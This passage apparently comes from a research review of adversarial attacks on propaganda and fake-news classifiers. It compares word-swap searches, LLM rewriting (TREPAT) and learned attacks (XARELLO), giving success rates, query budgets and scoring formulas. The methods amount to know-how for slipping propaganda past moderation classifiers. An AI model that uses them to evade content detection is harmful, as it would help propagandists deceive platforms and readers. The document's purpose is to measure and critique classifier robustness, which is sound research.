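A thesaurus therefore comes nearest to supplying synonyms, but none of the three sources is designed to supply a *neutral* word. WordNet groups words by meaning regardless of tone, so "disgraceful" leads to words such as "shameful" and "scandalous". Word vectors have the same problem. In a film review that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "terrible plot" became "horrific plot", along with a few other swaps. The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence. "Horrific" is at least as emotive as "terrible", so the classifier seems to have learned weights for particular words rather than a measure of how strongly the reviewer felt.

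### The "Despite" example and the BODEGA score

Przybyła and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to praise the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. They tested a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads text in both directions, which they had trained from scratch. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions before it replaced "Despite" with "Given", which lowered the classifier's probability of propaganda from 94.76% to about 45%. The odds fell by a factor of about 22, from about 18 to 1 to slightly worse than even.

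The altered sentence still contains "hysteria", so an annotator would very probably still label it as propaganda, which makes the new answer a mistake. A simple detector of emotive words would not have made this mistake. However, replacing "despite" with "given" turns the hysteria from an obstacle to seeing the administration as firm into a reason for doing so. Przybyła and colleagues regard this as a small change in meaning. That seems fair for deciding on the label, but less so for claiming that the sentence still makes the same point.

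The BODEGA score rates such a pair by multiplying three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. The semantic score is the automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the meaning survived. Character similarity is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six such edits. The longer sentence has 131 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 = 0.954. Przybyła and colleagues don't give the semantic score for this pair. If it were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.954 = 0.76. Had the classifier kept its answer, the score would have been 0, however good the rewrite.

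To score a whole attack, they average over all the texts, including those on which the attack failed. They also report the three components separately, with the two similarity measures averaged only over the texts whose answers changed. Multiplying the three reported components doesn't exactly reproduce the reported BODEGA score, because an average of products differs from a product of averages. Suppose an attack changes the answers to two sentences:

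| | Semantic score | Character similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
| Second sentence | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.641 |

The average of the two products is 0.641, but the product of the averages is 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.623. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (s × c) = average of s × average of c + covariance of s and c

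Rewrites that change more characters usually change more of the meaning too, so the covariance tends to be positive and the real score slightly higher than the product of the columns. For PWWS on propaganda sentences, the product is 0.45 and the reported score is 0.46, although rounding could explain the difference.

The score is useful for ranking attacks, but very different results can produce the same score. A score of 0.46 could mean that every answer changed after fairly heavy rewriting, or that half of them changed after very light rewriting. Looking at the share of changed answers and the similarity separately makes it easier to judge what a classifier depends on.

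### Results on propaganda sentences

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers on 416 sentences from the SemEval articles. The table gives each attack's average over the four classifiers, except for one attack that paraphrases whole sentences. The attacks were untargeted, so any change in a classifier's answer counted as a success.

| Attack | What it does | Answers changed | Semantic score | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per sentence |
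|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | swaps words, using word vectors | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |
| PWWS | swaps words, using WordNet | 74% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 132 |
| BERT-ATTACK | swaps words, using BERT | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| TextFooler | swaps words, matching part of speech | 72% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 62 |
| SememePSO | swaps words, with a population of candidates | 68% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 100 |
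| DeepWordBug | misspells words | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 27 |
| BAE | swaps and inserts words, using BERT | 21% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 33 |

Five of the six attacks that swap words changed at least two thirds of the answers with fairly small edits. The average sentence in the corpus has 112 characters, so a character similarity of 0.91 corresponds to about ten edited characters, or perhaps two words.

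The source of the substitutes made little difference. PWWS and BERT-ATTACK have the same BODEGA score, although PWWS uses a thesaurus and BERT-ATTACK a language model. BERT-ATTACK and BAE both take their candidates from BERT, yet BERT-ATTACK changed 72% of the answers and BAE only 21%. Przybyła and colleagues attribute such gaps to small implementation details. The percentages therefore depend on the search method at least as much as on the classifier. Tests with BAE alone would have made these classifiers look fairly robust.

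The next table shows the results for each classifier. In each pair of figures, the first is for untargeted attacks on all 416 sentences, and the second is for targeted attacks on only the propaganda sentences that the classifier had correctly flagged.

| Classifier | F1 before the attack | Changed by BERT-ATTACK | Changed by PWWS | Changed by Genetic | Highest BODEGA score of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
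| BiLSTM | 0.49 | 80% / 94% | 84% / 92% | 88% / 94% | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 70% / 79% | 75% / 72% | 84% / 84% | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 | 72% / 85% | 74% / 73% | 84% / 86% | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.68 | 67% / 78% | 64% / 71% | 78% / 85% | 0.44 / 0.53 |

The BiLSTM was the easiest to attack, but it was also a poor propaganda classifier. Its F1 of 0.49 is only a little above the score of about 0.45 it would get by labelling everything as propaganda. The "Despite" example comes from this classifier, so it is weak evidence about how the better ones behave.

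Przybyła and colleagues write that untargeted attacks on propaganda classifiers are always much harder to carry out than targeted ones. Their best scores support this for three classifiers, but the best score for BERT is 0.50 in both settings. With PWWS, the share of changed answers was slightly lower in the targeted setting for BERT and Gemma 2B.

In the untargeted test, BERT-ATTACK changed 79% of BERT's correct "propaganda" answers and 70% of its answers overall. If the correctly flagged sentences make up about a fifth of the 416, the attack must also have changed about 68% of the remaining answers, most of which would have been correct "not propaganda" answers. So when BERT had classified a sentence as "not propaganda", swapping a couple of words usually changed the answer to "propaganda". Some of these new answers may be right, because a search for a higher propaganda score can replace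 "criticised" with "savaged", which adds loaded language to the sentence. The targeted results are easier to interpret because that search can only remove or disguise propaganda, although it may still remove the marked technique.

### Larger classifiers

Gemma is a family of general-purpose language models from Google, used here in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger version had the highest F1 of the four classifiers. But Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer, more accurate models are no less vulnerable than BERT, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have a reason to evade the classifier.

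The evidence for this is weak for propaganda. The best targeted attack scored 0.53 against Gemma 7B and 0.50 against BERT. BERT-ATTACK changed almost the same share of answers for both (78% and 79%), so the higher score against Gemma came from rewrites that stayed slightly closer to the original. On all 416 sentences, Gemma 7B was harder to attack than BERT. The best attack scored 0.44 against Gemma and 0.50 against BERT, and PWWS changed 64% of Gemma's answers and 75% of BERT's.

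The targeted difference could also be due to chance. If about 29% of the 416 sentences are positive, as in the whole dataset, there are about 120 positive sentences, and each classifier had flagged only some of them. If it had flagged ninety, four or five answers would shift the percentage by five points. Each classifier was also tested on a different set of sentences, the ones it had classified correctly.

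The frequently quoted figure that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT comes from the fact-checking task, where the best targeted scores were 0.52 for Gemma and 0.41 for BERT. On news articles from strongly partisan outlets, attacks were less successful on Gemma 7B (0.31) than on BERT (0.57). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the models were also trained differently. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the Gemma models and stored the models at reduced precision.

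Size seemed to help against misspellings. DeepWordBug changed 64% of BERT's correct propaganda answers but only 29% of Gemma 7B's, possibly because Gemma's pretraining data contained far more misspelled text, so it could still recognise the words. Gemma had no such clear advantage against word swaps. It may identify words more reliably than BERT but rely on them about as heavily.

### Why a search overstates the effect of an ordinary swap

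A success rate of 72% means that the program found at least one damaging rewrite for 72% of the sentences. It doesn't mean that 72% of the rewrites were damaging. If each attempt has an independent chance q of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 76 independent attempts, a q of only 1.7% gives a success rate of about 72%. This is an illustration, not an estimate of q. BERT-ATTACK's 76 queries aren't 76 independent attempts, because some only measure the importance of words, and the program keeps useful swaps and builds on them. But the calculation shows how a classifier that withstands nearly every single swap could still fail the test on most sentences.

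Experiments that vary the search effort support this. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier with two kinds of search. A simple search that replaced one word after another changed 52% of the classifier's answers and altered 19% of the words on average. The full genetic search changed 97% of the answers and altered 14.7% of the words. Both attacks used the same classifier and the same method of choosing substitutes, so the 45-point difference came entirely from better searching.

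Longer texts give an automated search more words to try changing. Li and colleagues used BERT-ATTACK against a BERT classifier that separated fake from genuine news articles averaging 885 words. Changing about 1% of the words, or roughly ten per article, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5%. BERT-ATTACK needed 1,558 queries per article to find these changes. A journalist who changed ten words for reasons of style would be very unlikely to choose the same ten.

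Another kind of experiment replaces a fixed share of the words without using the classifier to find the ones that matter. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) does this with medical abstracts, at rates of 30%, 50% and 100%. Performance declined as the rate rose, but the paper reports limited sensitivity to synonyms at 30%, which is a larger share of words than many successful attacks change. Medical terms differ from political language, so the result can't be applied directly to propaganda, but it fits the view that the choice of words to replace matters more than the number.

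The BODEGA attacks could also send unlimited queries and get a precise score from the classifier each time, which few people outside a laboratory could do. Przybyła and colleagues point out that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Worst-case tests are still worthwhile, since a determined propagandist may well try many versions, but they don't show how a classifier would treat a sentence that an editor had toned down once.

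### Ukrainian posts labelled for manipulation

Mudryi and Ignatenko measured both a single swap and a full search on the same classifiers. One of their three datasets is closely related to propaganda. It consists of about 3,800 Telegram posts that the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua had people label for manipulation techniques, including loaded language and appeals to fear. As in BODEGA, the researchers reduced the labels to yes or no, and about 67% of the posts are labeled yes. The other two datasets, customer reviews and news headlines, are unrelated to propaganda.

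In the first test, the researchers replaced the thousand most frequent words in the training data, one at a time, with synonyms from a Ukrainian dictionary. They changed each synonym's ending to fit its role in the sentence, as Ukrainian grammar requires. When a post had many altered versions, each with one word replaced, they kept the version that lowered the classifier's performance most. In the second test, they ran Ukrainian versions of TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, which could replace several words in a post.

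| Classifier (manipulation posts) | Accuracy before | After the worst single swap | After TextFooler | After BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.4% | −5.3 points | −33.8 points | −23.0 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 80.1% | −2.8 points | −32.7 points | −18.6 points |
| SBERT | 81.7% | −7.1 points | −36.6 points | −24.6 points |

The most harmful single synonym reduced accuracy by no more than about seven points, so a randomly chosen one would reduce it much less. But the posts average 83 words, and one word matters more in a single sentence. The test also used only the most frequent words, so it may have missed much of the emotive vocabulary, because individual insults and dramatic adjectives are rarer than everyday words. It is therefore better evidence about ordinary edits than about edits to emotive words.

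Under the full TextFooler attack, accuracy fell to between 45% and 48%. Always answering "manipulative" would have scored about 67%. The attack changed 41% to 45% of the originally correct answers, compared with 72% of all answers in BODEGA. BERT-ATTACK changed 23% to 30%. The two studies differ in language, text length, classifiers and the filters on acceptable replacements, and any of these could explain the gap between the TextFooler results.

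Many of the replacements were also poor. Mudryi and Ignatenko checked 100 examples for each dataset and method, and accepted a replacement if it kept the grammatical form and meaning of the original. Depending on the dataset, they accepted 23% to 40% of the single swaps, 38% to 51% of TextFooler's replacements and 36% to 42% of BERT-ATTACK's. They describe BERT-ATTACK's replacements as the best overall, but these ranges don't support that. In one review, BERT-ATTACK changed "very nice cookie" to "very nice milk". TextFooler replaced about 10% to 12% of the words in a manipulation post, or eight to ten words, so most altered posts probably contained at least one replacement that changed the meaning. A post can lose some of its meaning and still be manipulative, but nobody relabelled the altered posts to check whether they were.

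The researchers then tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on a sample of texts whose altered versions had fooled the fine-tuned classifiers. On the manipulation posts, TextFooler's changes lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 73.1%, and BERT-ATTACK's lowered it from 72.0% to 64.2%. All of these altered texts had changed another classifier's answer, but GPT-4o lost only seven or eight points, so most of the damage was specific to the classifier that the search had queried. If the replacements had usually removed the manipulation, GPT-4o's answers should have changed more often, although a model that often missed real changes would produce the same result. The test doesn't show how GPT-4o would handle a search aimed at it, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

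### Replacing only the emotive words

None of these experiments isolates emotive vocabulary. The searches replace whichever words lower the classifier's score, and the single-swap test replaces frequent words. A direct test would replace only the loaded words with neutral ones, in the same way for every sentence and without using the classifier's output. No published study seems to have done this with propaganda labels, although a small search could have missed one.

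*MANTIS* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a test of fake news detectors. A language model rewrote whole articles along three dimensions, including emotional expression. It had to keep the central claim, and it received neither the correct label nor any feedback from the detectors. It made fake stories more neutral and genuine stories more emotional. Both changes should mislead a detector that treats strong emotion as a sign of falsehood.

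Four prompted language models each did worse on celebrity news after at least one of three kinds of rewrite, which changed the emotion, the writing style, or the framing to encourage readers to share the story. Llama 3.1 8B judged 42 articles correctly at first and then got them wrong only after the emotion rewrite. The equivalent counts were 41 for writing style and 82 for framing. The 42 articles are just under 3% of the 1,584 in the test set. This is a minimum for the emotion rewrite, since it leaves out articles that also failed after another kind, but it still suggests that a fixed change of tone does much less damage than a guided search.

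The comparison with propaganda is limited because calmer wording can remove a sentence's only propaganda technique, while a false story told calmly is still false. In *MANTIS*, two annotators agreed that 58 of 60 rewritten articles had kept their factual claims.

The SemEval corpus contains most of what a direct test needs, because its annotators marked the exact words used for loaded language and name calling. A researcher could replace those words in sentences that also contain another technique, such as a false dilemma, and ask people to confirm that the label for that other technique still applies.

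As a control, the researcher would also need to replace an equal number of unmarked words in the same sentences with ordinary synonyms. Among sentences that still contain a technique without their emotive words, let E be the share where the classifier's answer changes when those words are removed, and C the share where it changes after the control swaps. The difference E − C would then estimate how much the classifier depends on emotive words specifically. If E were 40%, a C of 35% would mean the classifier is fragile to word changes in general, while a C of 5% would mean it detects vocabulary. BODEGA's success rates can't distinguish between these cases, because changing "Despite" and leaving "hysteria" in place counts as the same kind of success as removing an insult.

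## Simplifying and paraphrasing whole sentences

Simplifying or paraphrasing a sentence usually changes several words and often rearranges the sentence. If a classifier's output changes after a single word is swapped, that word must be the cause, whereas a change after a full rewrite could come from any of the edits. A full rewrite is also more likely to remove the propaganda technique itself. These invented rewrites show the difference.

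| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Residents begged for a reprieve, but the council rammed through its disgraceful parking charge. |
| Word swap | Residents begged for a reprieve, but the council rammed through its shameful parking charge. |
| Paraphrase | Despite residents' pleas for a delay, the council forced through its shameful parking charge. |
| Simplification | People asked the council to wait. The council still brought in a bad parking charge. |

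The word swap and the paraphrase are about as angry as the original. The simplification is milder because it replaces "begged", "rammed through" and "disgraceful" with common words. Annotators might disagree about whether "bad" still counts as loaded language. The simplification also splits the sentence in two, so a classifier that labels single sentences produces two labels, and the first sentence contains nothing to flag.

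### How TREPAT uses rewrites

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) reports the main experiment of this kind on propaganda. Its attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to rewrite a text and then searches for the parts of the rewrite that change the classifier's prediction.

In one TREPAT example, the model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT compares the two versions and finds three edits: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". It can apply any combination of these, so this rewrite yields 2³ − 1 = 7 new sentences. "Surge" is stronger than "rise", while "unease" is milder than "discontent". The search can therefore make the sentence more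 or less dramatic, depending on which lowers the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

TREPAT tests sentences with one edit each, keeps the few that lower the classifier's confidence most, and adds more edits to those until the classifier's answer changes. If it runs out of edits, the language model rewrites the best version so far and the search continues. TREPAT ignores edits that only add or only delete words, since these often come from text the model has moved elsewhere. It also ignores edits that replace most of a passage.

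Przybyła and colleagues allowed at most 50 queries per text, because they estimate that social media platforms let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. On the BODEGA propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK changed 70% of a BERT classifier's answers with unlimited queries but 35% with 50. BERT-ATTACK first hides each word in turn, which uses about half of the 50 queries because the sentences average 24 words.

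### Simplification compared with other rewrites

Before the main test, the researchers compared six instructions to the language model on 400 propaganda sentences. The scores below are averages over the four types of classifier used in BODEGA. The BODEGA score combines changes in the classifiers' answers with similarity to the original sentence.

| Instruction | BODEGA score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
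| Write less formally | 0.2631 | 0.751 |
| Make changes | 0.2478 | 0.762 |
| Rephrase | 0.2420 | 0.755 |
| Simplify | 0.2400 | 0.762 |
| Write more formally | 0.2400 | 0.757 |
| Paraphrase | 0.2361 | 0.762 |

Simplification did about as well as plain rephrasing, since the gap of 0.002 is far too small to mean anything. The informal style beat simplification by only 0.023, but it also came first for fact-checking and for news from partisan outlets, so its advantage is probably real. The formal style came first on Twitter threads, where the original text is already informal. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that the best style is one that differs from the original.

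The simplifications were also fairly light, because the model was always instructed to keep its changes small or to try to preserve the meaning. TREPAT then split each simplification into separate edits and used the classifier's score to choose among them. The score of 0.2400 therefore shows that edits from simplifications are about as useful to an attacker as those from other rewrites. It doesn't measure how often one ordinary simplification would change a label.

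### The trade-off between changed answers and kept meaning

For the main test on propaganda, the researchers used the informal style and compared two versions of the attack. One submitted each rewrite whole, and the other combined small edits as described above. Each table cell gives the share of answers changed, the semantic score and the BODEGA score, with at most 50 queries.

| Classifier | Whole rewrites | Combined small edits | BERT-ATTACK (word swaps) |
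|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 75% / 0.56 / 0.22 | 55% / 0.75 / 0.35 | 48% / 0.75 / 0.33 |
| BERT | 56% / 0.54 / 0.16 | 39% / 0.71 / 0.23 | 35% / 0.72 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2B | 73% / 0.44 / 0.16 | 49% / 0.73 / 0.31 | 41% / 0.74 / 0.28 |
| Gemma 7B | 75% / 0.41 / 0.16 | 39% / 0.72 / 0.24 | 36% / 0.74 / 0.25 |

Whole rewrites changed more of every classifier's answers than combined small edits did, but they kept much less of the meaning. A whole rewrite includes every edit the language model made, even those that didn't help change the answer, and each can take the text further from the original. Combining small edits avoids much of this because the search stops as soon as the answer changes. Against BERT, the character similarity was 0.46 for whole rewrites and 0.82 for combined edits. In a sentence of average length, that is about 60 changed characters compared with about 20.

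Dividing the BODEGA score by the share of changed answers gives the average quality of a successful rewrite:

- Whole rewrites: 0.156 / 0.5625 = 0.28
- Combined small edits: 0.231 / 0.387 = 0.60

Whole rewrites scored 0.28 for each of BERT's answers they changed, so they would have scored only 0.28 overall even if they had changed every answer. Combined edits scored nearly as much, 0.23, by changing 39% of the answers.

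The combined edits are more informative about what a classifier relies on, because if two small edits change its answer, they point to what it may have been using. With a semantic score of 0.54, the rewrite may have lost the propaganda technique, and the classifier may be right to change its answer. Such cases probably account for some of the 17-point difference between 56% and 39%, but nobody relabelled the sentences to count them.

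As in the untargeted word-swap tests, a switch to "propaganda" counted as a success, and an informal rewrite can add loaded language. For example, "they know nothing at all about catholicism" became "they don't have a clue about catholicism", which is slightly more scornful, and "Sleipnir has eight legs" became "sleipnir has eight hooves!" Informal restyling is therefore a poor substitute for neutral rewriting, and these results are weak evidence about whether classifiers depend on emotive words.

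### Human preferences and euphemisms

Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the best competing attack on each classifier, usually a version of BERT-ATTACK. They saw the original text and both altered versions in random order. In the propaganda cases where they chose between the two, they judged TREPAT better at keeping the meaning 63.57% of the time. The sample had 165 propaganda sentences, which gives a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. They found TREPAT's version more natural in 52.52% of cases, nearly an even split.

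The automatic semantic score did not reflect this difference. Against BERT, combined edits scored 0.71 and BERT-ATTACK scored 0.72. One sentence about the *Guardian* newspaper suggests why people's judgments differed from the score. BERT-ATTACK changed "Guardian" to "forward", a single-word edit that removes the subject of the sentence. TREPAT changed "rowed back" to "it revised" and "verified facts" to "confirmed data", which is clumsy but keeps the point.

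The linguists picked the better of two versions, so the winner could still be a poor rewrite. When both linguists chose a version of the same sentence, they agreed on meaning 75% of the time, against 50% expected from guessing. They judged the overall meaning and did not check whether a propaganda technique was still present.

That distinction matters because language models often replace crude, toxic or sensitive wording with euphemisms, as Przybyła and colleagues describe. The researchers consider this a limitation because the results stray too far from the original to be useful. For propaganda, it is also a source of bias, since removing a crude word may change the correct label.

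TREPAT limits the size of edits, which removes most of the euphemisms from the combined edits. The whole rewrites changed so much of the text that they don't seem to have had the same limits, so euphemisms may explain some of their additional successes. The attack used OLMo 7B, a small open model from 2024, and another model might soften the text more or less.

### Paraphrasing without the classifier's score

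The original BODEGA experiments included an older paraphraser called SCPN, a neural network trained on paraphrases that its developers made by machine translation between English and Czech. Unlike the other attacks in the benchmark, it produces a batch of paraphrases without using the classifier's score to guide its changes. The attack succeeds if one of the paraphrases changes the classifier's answer.

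Przybyła and colleagues report that SCPN's paraphrases changed 54% of answers on propaganda sentences, averaged over the four classifiers. But the semantic score was only 0.38 and the character similarity 0.48, resulting in a BODEGA score of 0.11. Many of the paraphrases had probably lost so much of the original meaning that the old labels were no longer reliable.

The effect was much stronger on propaganda sentences that the classifier had correctly flagged:

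| Classifier | Answers changed, all sentences | Answers changed, correctly flagged propaganda | Semantic score, correctly flagged propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 55% | 98% | 0.37 |
| BERT | 47% | 79% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2B | 62% | 74% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 51% | 86% | 0.36 |

One possible explanation is that paraphrasing removes the emotive words that a "propaganda" label depends on. Another is that classifiers tend to label garbled text "not propaganda" because about 70% of their training sentences had that label. SCPN's results fit both explanations.

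These figures also give a rough idea of how often a single paraphrase changes an answer. SCPN used 11 or 12 queries per sentence, which suggests about ten paraphrases each. For 54% of the sentences, at least one paraphrase changed the answer. The share of individual paraphrases that did so would therefore be between about 5%, if only one succeeded for each of those sentences, and 54%, if all of them did.

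The whole-rewrite version of TREPAT gives a similarly wide range. It changed BERT's answers on 234 of the 416 sentences using about 10,800 queries, so about 2% of the rewrites it tested succeeded. The chance that a first attempt succeeds is probably higher, because the search stops early on easy sentences and keeps trying on difficult ones. That chance can't be higher than 56%, the share of sentences for which any attempt worked.

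### Simplifications written by people

Using existing simplified texts is a better way to measure the effect of ordinary simplification. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) did this for several other classification tasks in *Simpler becomes Harder*. They took pairs of original and simplified sentences from six collections in English, German and Italian. People had either written the simplified versions or matched them to the originals by hand. They ran each classifier on both sentences in a pair and counted how often its predictions differed.

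The largest collection, Newsela, has about 61,000 sentence pairs from English news articles. Language experts who had no contact with the classifiers rewrote the articles at four levels of difficulty, mainly for readers who need easier text. The English classifiers sorted the sentences by topic, sentiment and emotion, and as real or fake news.

Across all languages and tasks, about 20% of answers changed on average. The highest rate was about 50%, on Newsela, and stronger simplifications changed more answers. Unlike TREPAT, the study didn't search for damaging edits, and it tested every classifier on the same simplified sentences. It therefore measures how often simplification changes an answer when the edits aren't chosen to do so.

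Some of the changes were minor. The English sentiment classifier had five levels, so moving from "very negative" to "negative" counted as a change. When Anschütz and colleagues ignored changes of one level, its change rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. Merging five emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, into a single negative class lowered the emotion classifier's rate by only about five points. A propaganda classifier with only yes and no as outputs can't make such small changes, so its rate might well be lower than the 50% on Newsela.

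The researchers also compared the number of characters changed in each pair with the number of classifiers that changed their answer. The correlation was only about 0.34 to 0.35 in each language, so the amount of rewriting explains just part of the effect. In one Italian collection that records the type of edit in each pair, changes to individual words affected the answers about as often as changes to phrases and sentence structure, or more often, so word choice seems to matter as much as structure for those classifiers.

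It is less clear whether the changed answers were wrong. The researchers assume that a good simplification keeps the topic and emotion of the original. But the stronger simplifications sometimes leave out information, and they acknowledge that collections of simplified sentences contain factual errors. Nobody relabelled the simplified sentences. The researchers also didn't test equally extensive rewrites that were no easier to read, so the study can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of rewriting in general.

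The emotion and sentiment results are probably the most relevant to propaganda, because so many propaganda labels depend on emotive words. They show that a classifier's predictions can change often even when the text wasn't altered to cause errors. But simplifying a text is more likely to change its correct label for loaded language than its correct topic label.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 on the first 1,000 Newsela sentences at each level. It was much more consistent than the specialised classifier on fake news but only slightly more so on emotion and sentiment. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models may behave differently.

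### Fake news after a paraphrase

Fake news detection suits this kind of test because a false claim is still false after a faithful paraphrase. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors, ranging from word-counting methods to fine-tuned language models. Three language models paraphrased both the real and the fake items, without guidance from the detectors' scores.

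On a collection of about 10,500 items about COVID-19, every detector did worse after paraphrasing, but not by much:

| Version | BERT's F1 | Average F1 of all 17 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Paraphrased by GPT | 0.922 | 0.874 |
| Paraphrased by Llama | 0.902 | 0.863 |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus | 0.877 | 0.842 |

The trade-off seen in TREPAT also appears here. GPT's paraphrases were the most similar to the originals on an automatic measure and did the least damage, while those from Pegasus, an older model, were by far the least similar and did the most. Some of the losses may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the original claim.

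Results were mixed on the second collection, political statements with six levels of truthfulness. BERT's F1 rose slightly, from 0.232 to 0.251, when GPT paraphrased the statements. But the detectors were hardly better than guessing on the original statements, so their scores had little room to fall.

Das and Dodge also looked for changes in sentiment. They gave each text a positive score P and a negative score N, and measured the shift between the human version (h) and the paraphrase (l):

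S = (P_h − N_h) − (P_l − N_l)

The difference P − N runs from −1 to 1, so a shift of more than 1 means the sentiment switched between positive and negative. On the COVID-19 data, about 0.45% of GPT's paraphrases shifted by more than 1, and about 6.9% by more than 0.5. Some of these paraphrases were still rated as very similar to the original. In one case, BERT correctly identified a fake item containing words such as "hoax" and "misinformation", but accepted Llama's paraphrase, which contained the phrase "essential tip", as real. The researchers suggest that the change in sentiment explains the error, but they chose this example because the detector had failed on it.

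The small losses on the COVID-19 data suggest that ordinary paraphrase harms classifiers far less than a search does. We can't use them to estimate the losses for propaganda classifiers, though, because a shift in sentiment can also change whether a text is correctly labeled as propaganda.

### Persuasive passages after one rewrite

No published study seems to measure how often one ordinary simplification changes a propaganda classifier's answer, although a limited search could have missed one. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, by testing paraphrases. It uses persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models rewrote each passage in several ways, including a plain paraphrase and a version with subtler persuasion. The same four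 models, given no examples or special training, then judged whether a passage was persuasive.

Across the English passages, the plain paraphrases lowered F1 by only 0.67% on average, while the subtler versions lowered it by 20.42%. The pattern was similar in five other languages. The news passages are closest to the propaganda corpus because they come from the 2023 competition with the list of 23 techniques.

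| Detector (English news passages) | F1, original | F1, paraphrased | F1, subtler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 |

These scores understate the effect on the persuasive passages themselves. Half of the passages in each test were non-persuasive, and the researchers rewrote only the persuasive half. Let r be the share of persuasive passages that a detector finds, and f the share of non-persuasive ones that it wrongly flags. With equal numbers of both,

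F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Since f stays the same, it cancels out when comparing r before and after a rewrite:

r_after / r_before = [F1_after / (2 − F1_after)] / [F1_before / (2 − F1_before)]

By this calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini found about 8% fewer of the paraphrased passages than of the originals, and 57% fewer of the subtler ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash found nearly as many of the paraphrased passages as of the originals, and about 20% fewer of the subtler ones. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over the four rewriting models. They also show only the net loss. If a detector missed ten passages it had found before but found ten it had missed, the loss would be zero even though twenty answers had changed.

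The original labels may no longer fit the subtler versions. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the generated English texts, and 97.69% met the criteria for persuasion. This suggests that the detectors often missed persuasion that people could still recognise. However, the sample mixed all the types of rewriting, and the annotators judged persuasion in general, so a passage that had lost its loaded language could still pass if a persuasive argument remained. Modzelewski and colleagues found more uses of "might" and more plain statements in the subtler versions, so the wording had become milder.

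The Reddit passages add little, because the best detector scored only 0.667 on the originals, the same as a program that always answers yes. The news results are more useful, and they differ greatly between the two kinds of rewrite. Prompted models mostly kept their answers when a paraphrase preserved the strength of the persuasion, but changed many of them when the paraphrase made the persuasion less obvious. A classifier fine-tuned on marked propaganda sentences might react more strongly to a plain paraphrase, because it could have learned particular words from its training corpus, but this experiment didn't include one.

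## What the changed words show

After a successful attack, researchers can look at which words the program replaced. If most were emotive, that would suggest the classifier depends on emotive words. In propaganda sentences, some successful edits turn an insult into a bland word, but others garble a word, change a verb ending or swap one ordinary noun for another.

### An attack that learns from other sentences

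Most attacks treat each sentence separately, so a weakness they find may apply only to that sentence. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, present XARELLO, an attack that first learns from many attempts on the same classifier.

BERT proposes twenty substitutes for each token in a sentence. A neural network estimates how much each possible swap would help to change the classifier's answer, and the program makes the swap with the highest estimate. During the learning phase, the program also tries some swaps at random. After each swap it checks the classifier's new probability of propaganda, p, and adjusts the network's estimates. A swap that changes the answer earns a reward of 1. If the classifier originally answered "propaganda", any other word swap earns

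reward = p before the swap − p after the swap

Lowering p from 0.90 to 0.70 therefore earns 0.20. For sentences that the classifier originally labelled "not propaganda", the program reverses the sign.

The researchers trained the network on 2,920 sentences, then tested it without further training on the 416 BODEGA sentences used for the other attacks. Each cell below shows the share of answers changed and the average number of queries per sentence.

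| Classifier | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO without learning | XARELLO after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 80% / 61 | 93% / 61 | 99% / 15 |
| BERT | 70% / 80 | 77% / 90 | 96% / 30 |
| Gemma 2B | 72% / 78 | 90% / 60 | 99% / 15 |

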